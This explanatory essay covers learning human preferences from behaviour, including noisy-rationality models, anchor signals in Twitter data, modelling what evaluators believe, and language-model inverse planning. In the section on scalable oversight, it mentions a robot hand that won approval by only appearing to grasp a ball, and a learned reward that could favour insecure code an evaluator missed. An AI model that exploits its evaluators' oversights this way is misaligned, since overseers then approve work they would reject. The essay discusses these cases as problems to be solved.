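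The researchers' main model assumed noisy rationality and used Bayes' rule to infer the value of each candy from each choice. Its rankings differed from the students' average rankings by 2.3 places on average. The difference was 7.0 places for a model based only on how surprising the choice was, and 17.8 for one based only on how likely the choice would be if the person liked the target candy best. Simple rules, such as counting the candies given up, also did worse than the main model. For most students, a model needed at least four such rules to do as well as the main one.

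Another 42 students did a version in which the bags contained electric shocks instead of candy, and judged which shocks the person found tolerable. Their results were less uniform. Two versions of the noisy-rationality model best described groups of 8 and 12 students. Surface rules worked better for another 9, and 10 students did not fit into any group.

These results support Armstrong's claim that people share assumptions about each other, at least in simple cases. But noisy rationality fitted best, and assuming it means mistaking systematic errors for preferences. The cards also showed every option, so the students never had to consider whether the person had overlooked a bag. A machine that copied these judgements might be no better at recognising the ice driver's oversight.

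### What would a perfect model of the brain settle?

Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that the answer would be no, unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong answered in a second essay with the same main title, *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge:

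- *Black-box* knowledge is the full policy.
- *White-box* knowledge is the algorithm that produces the policy, without labels on its parts.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences".

A perfect brain model would take us from the first level to the second. Armstrong thinks that a preference for simple explanations works well for that step, but not for the step to the third level. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram, or label almost the whole brain "action selector" and leave the other two parts only to pass information along. The second labelling is nearly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between the parts.

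Further assumptions can exclude such labellings. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so the part that changes with every glance at the road is probably not the driver's preferences. Armstrong also suggests rules such as treating red faces and shouting as signs of anger. Each rule narrows the possibilities, but someone who already understands people has to supply it.

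We could still use brain data to answer narrower questions. If we could trace how the sight of ice affects the driver's brain, we might learn whether that information reaches the processes that control steering. That would help us tell an oversight from a decision, even if we could not identify everything the driver wants.

One reader asked whether preferences are part of the algorithm at all, or just the output of a function that exists only in onlookers' heads. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the system, though possibly a natural one. Another reader gave the example of hockey teams switching ends for the second period. The change is much easier to describe if we separate each team's aim from its tactics, so an AI system should find the separation useful too.

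The hockey example is a good argument against the indifferent planner, which has no aim to carry over to the other end. It doesn't rule out the double negative, because a team that wanted to lose and always chose the worst way of losing would also switch ends. Armstrong answered that experiments would have to show how easily a system without human theory of mind finds the same division.

### Choosing what to ask for

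Different kinds of evidence can compensate for each other's weaknesses. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) treats many kinds of evidence as approximately rational choices from a set of options, which may be unstated. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence that they disliked what it was about to do. How they chose to intervene is also evidence, since people are more likely to use the off switch to prevent a disaster and a gentle push to correct a small error.

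In Milli's experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better for later refinements. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best choice also depends on how reliably people act. With the same noise level for both types of feedback, demonstrations were more informative when the simulated people were highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when they were very noisy.

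Suppose a driver has ten routes to work, and only two would reveal anything about the driver's attitude to ice. A driver who chooses almost at random will take one of the other eight about 80% of the time, so most trips add nothing. Asking the driver to choose between the two informative routes leaves out the eight that add nothing. But if the driver is very reliable, a choice among all ten can rule out many aims at once, whereas a comparison of two routes provides at most one bit of information.

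Milli considers people who would rather not have a tempting option available, and shows that what they preferred before the temptation arose can be recovered from their choices between menus, if they foresee the temptation, but not from their choices within a given menu alone. For example, a driver who can't resist an icy shortcut might reveal more by choosing a navigation app that hides it than by driving. For n items, the method needs on the order of n² log n comparisons, or n log n for an approximate answer.

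### One clear signal among many unclear ones

Milli and colleagues used one explicit signal to interpret many ambiguous ones on Twitter. People may click on a tweet because they value it, or reply because it makes them angry. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody pressed it on a notification they valued. They call this signal an *anchor* because it connects the other behaviour to value.

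An anchor such as the "See less often" button makes it possible to estimate how often users value the notifications they reply to, without deciding in advance how much a reply is worth. As a simplified example, suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 5% of the total, but never on ones they value. They must then press it on 10% of the ones they don't value. Suppose the same rate applies to unwanted notifications that they reply to. If they press the button on only 1% of all the notifications they reply to, about a tenth of those are unwanted, and users value the other 90%.

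This version assumes that the chance of pressing the button depends only on whether the user values the notification. When Milli and colleagues applied a similar assumption to three days of data, most kinds of engagement implausibly seemed to be evidence that the user did not value the notification. They realised that people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and only then press "See less often". Allowing for this changed the estimates considerably.

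| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued it, ignoring this habit | Estimate allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Followed a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |

The second set of estimates is more plausible, but the researchers judged the estimates mainly by their plausibility. They had no independent record of what users valued, and suggest comparing the estimates with surveys. They also relied on rough assumptions about older data, including that users valued none of the notifications sent at random.

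An "avoid this road" button in a navigation app could serve as an anchor. But a driver who never noticed ice on the road would have no reason to press it, so the model might infer that they were happy with the road.

### Interpreting feedback from someone who missed something

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address this problem by modelling what the person giving feedback believes has happened. In an example they mention, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A system with a model of the evaluators' beliefs could learn that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, rather than just to be in front of it.

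In the formal model, a rating is the sum of the features a person believes are present, each multiplied by how much the person values it. One example uses a child's ratings of four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

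These are four equations with four unknowns. The only solution is that the child values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear plots at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. With three stories, one value could remain unknown, unless we also knew, for example, that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

In the second example, an evaluator rates computer code and misses a security flaw. If the evaluator notices no flaws in any sample, the ratings don't show how much they mind flaws. A system could fit the ratings perfectly and still reward insecure code. Adding one sample in which the evaluator does notice a flaw solves the problem, even if they still miss the original one. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the examples cover every combination of features that can occur.

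Likewise, if a driver didn't notice ice on a trip, we should treat their rating of it as a rating of a clear road, and we need at least one trip on which they saw the ice. But this requires knowing what the driver noticed, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate people's beliefs, because those models may already represent the concepts people use. Their work is theoretical, and they leave this proposal for others to test.

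### Language models as interpreters

Language models learn from vast amounts of human talk about goals, excuses and mistakes. In 2020, Armstrong described an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let a system use psychology papers, Wikipedia and fiction. In his pessimistic scenario, the examples are not enough, and the system treats a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour. He illustrates the difficulty with a saying attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn about preferences from it, a reader has to consider who said it, what they had experienced and how literally they meant it, which already requires an understanding of people.

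*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) combines a language model with Bayes' rule. The language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants, so the researchers don't have to list every possible aim themselves. It also estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis.

In Gelpí and colleagues' main example, someone starts near an open Chinese restaurant and walks past a Mexican one to a room from which they can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open. They then turn back and eat at the Chinese restaurant. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, they probably prefer Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, their preferences are probably weak or inconsistent. Gelpí and colleagues gave several methods the same 20 hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. All the methods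 used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Method | Probability of the expected ranking when the Japanese restaurant is closed | Probability of weak or inconsistent preferences when it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 15% |
| Language model with Bayes' rule | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Language model reasoning step by step | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning and action | 3.7% | 21.7% |
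| Reflexion, a method that reviews its own answers | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Language model answering directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |

In the closed case, three of the methods ended up less confident in the expected ranking than they began. ReAct and Reflexion increasingly favoured the conclusion that the person preferred Chinese food, because that is what the person ate. The language model could apparently judge each step, but combined the steps badly without Bayes' rule. The researchers invented the walks, so the test shows agreement with their reasoning rather than with any real person's tastes.

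The system meets the definition of learning from behaviour alone used here, because it received no statement from the person it observed. It would not meet a definition that also excluded other people's statements, because its hypotheses and its estimates of how likely they are come from what millions of other people have said and written. For the ice driver, it would probably suggest an oversight or a hurry long before a preference for unmarked ice. The log lacks normative assumptions of this kind, and the language model supplies them without anyone having to specify them.

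A language model's assumptions are harder to check because nobody has stated them. The model may share people's tendency to overestimate how rational others are, as Liu and colleagues found with older models. It may also misread someone unusual, such as a driver who really does enjoy surprises, because what most people would mean by an action is poor evidence of what that person means.

### What actions show that people cannot report

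Supporters of the bottom-up approach can reply that explicit answers are scarce, while people produce behaviour data without being asked. Sometimes a designer can also serve people better without measuring what they value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) analyses systems that recommend whatever people are most likely to click on or watch, and finds that this can make users much worse off. Mixing popular items with risky ones that a few users might love makes users substantially better off, with little loss of engagement and without measuring how much they benefit. The result comes from theory and simulations, and it still relies on a model of how engagement relates to benefit.

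Behaviour is also often better evidence of people's limits than of their aims. The Lunar Lander players could say that they wanted to land between the flags, but probably not that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Few drivers could say how many tenths of a second they take to notice a braking car, or how many steps ahead they plan. A driver who has never noticed the ice can truthfully say that they want to avoid it, but we need the log and a weather record to learn that they cross it most mornings.
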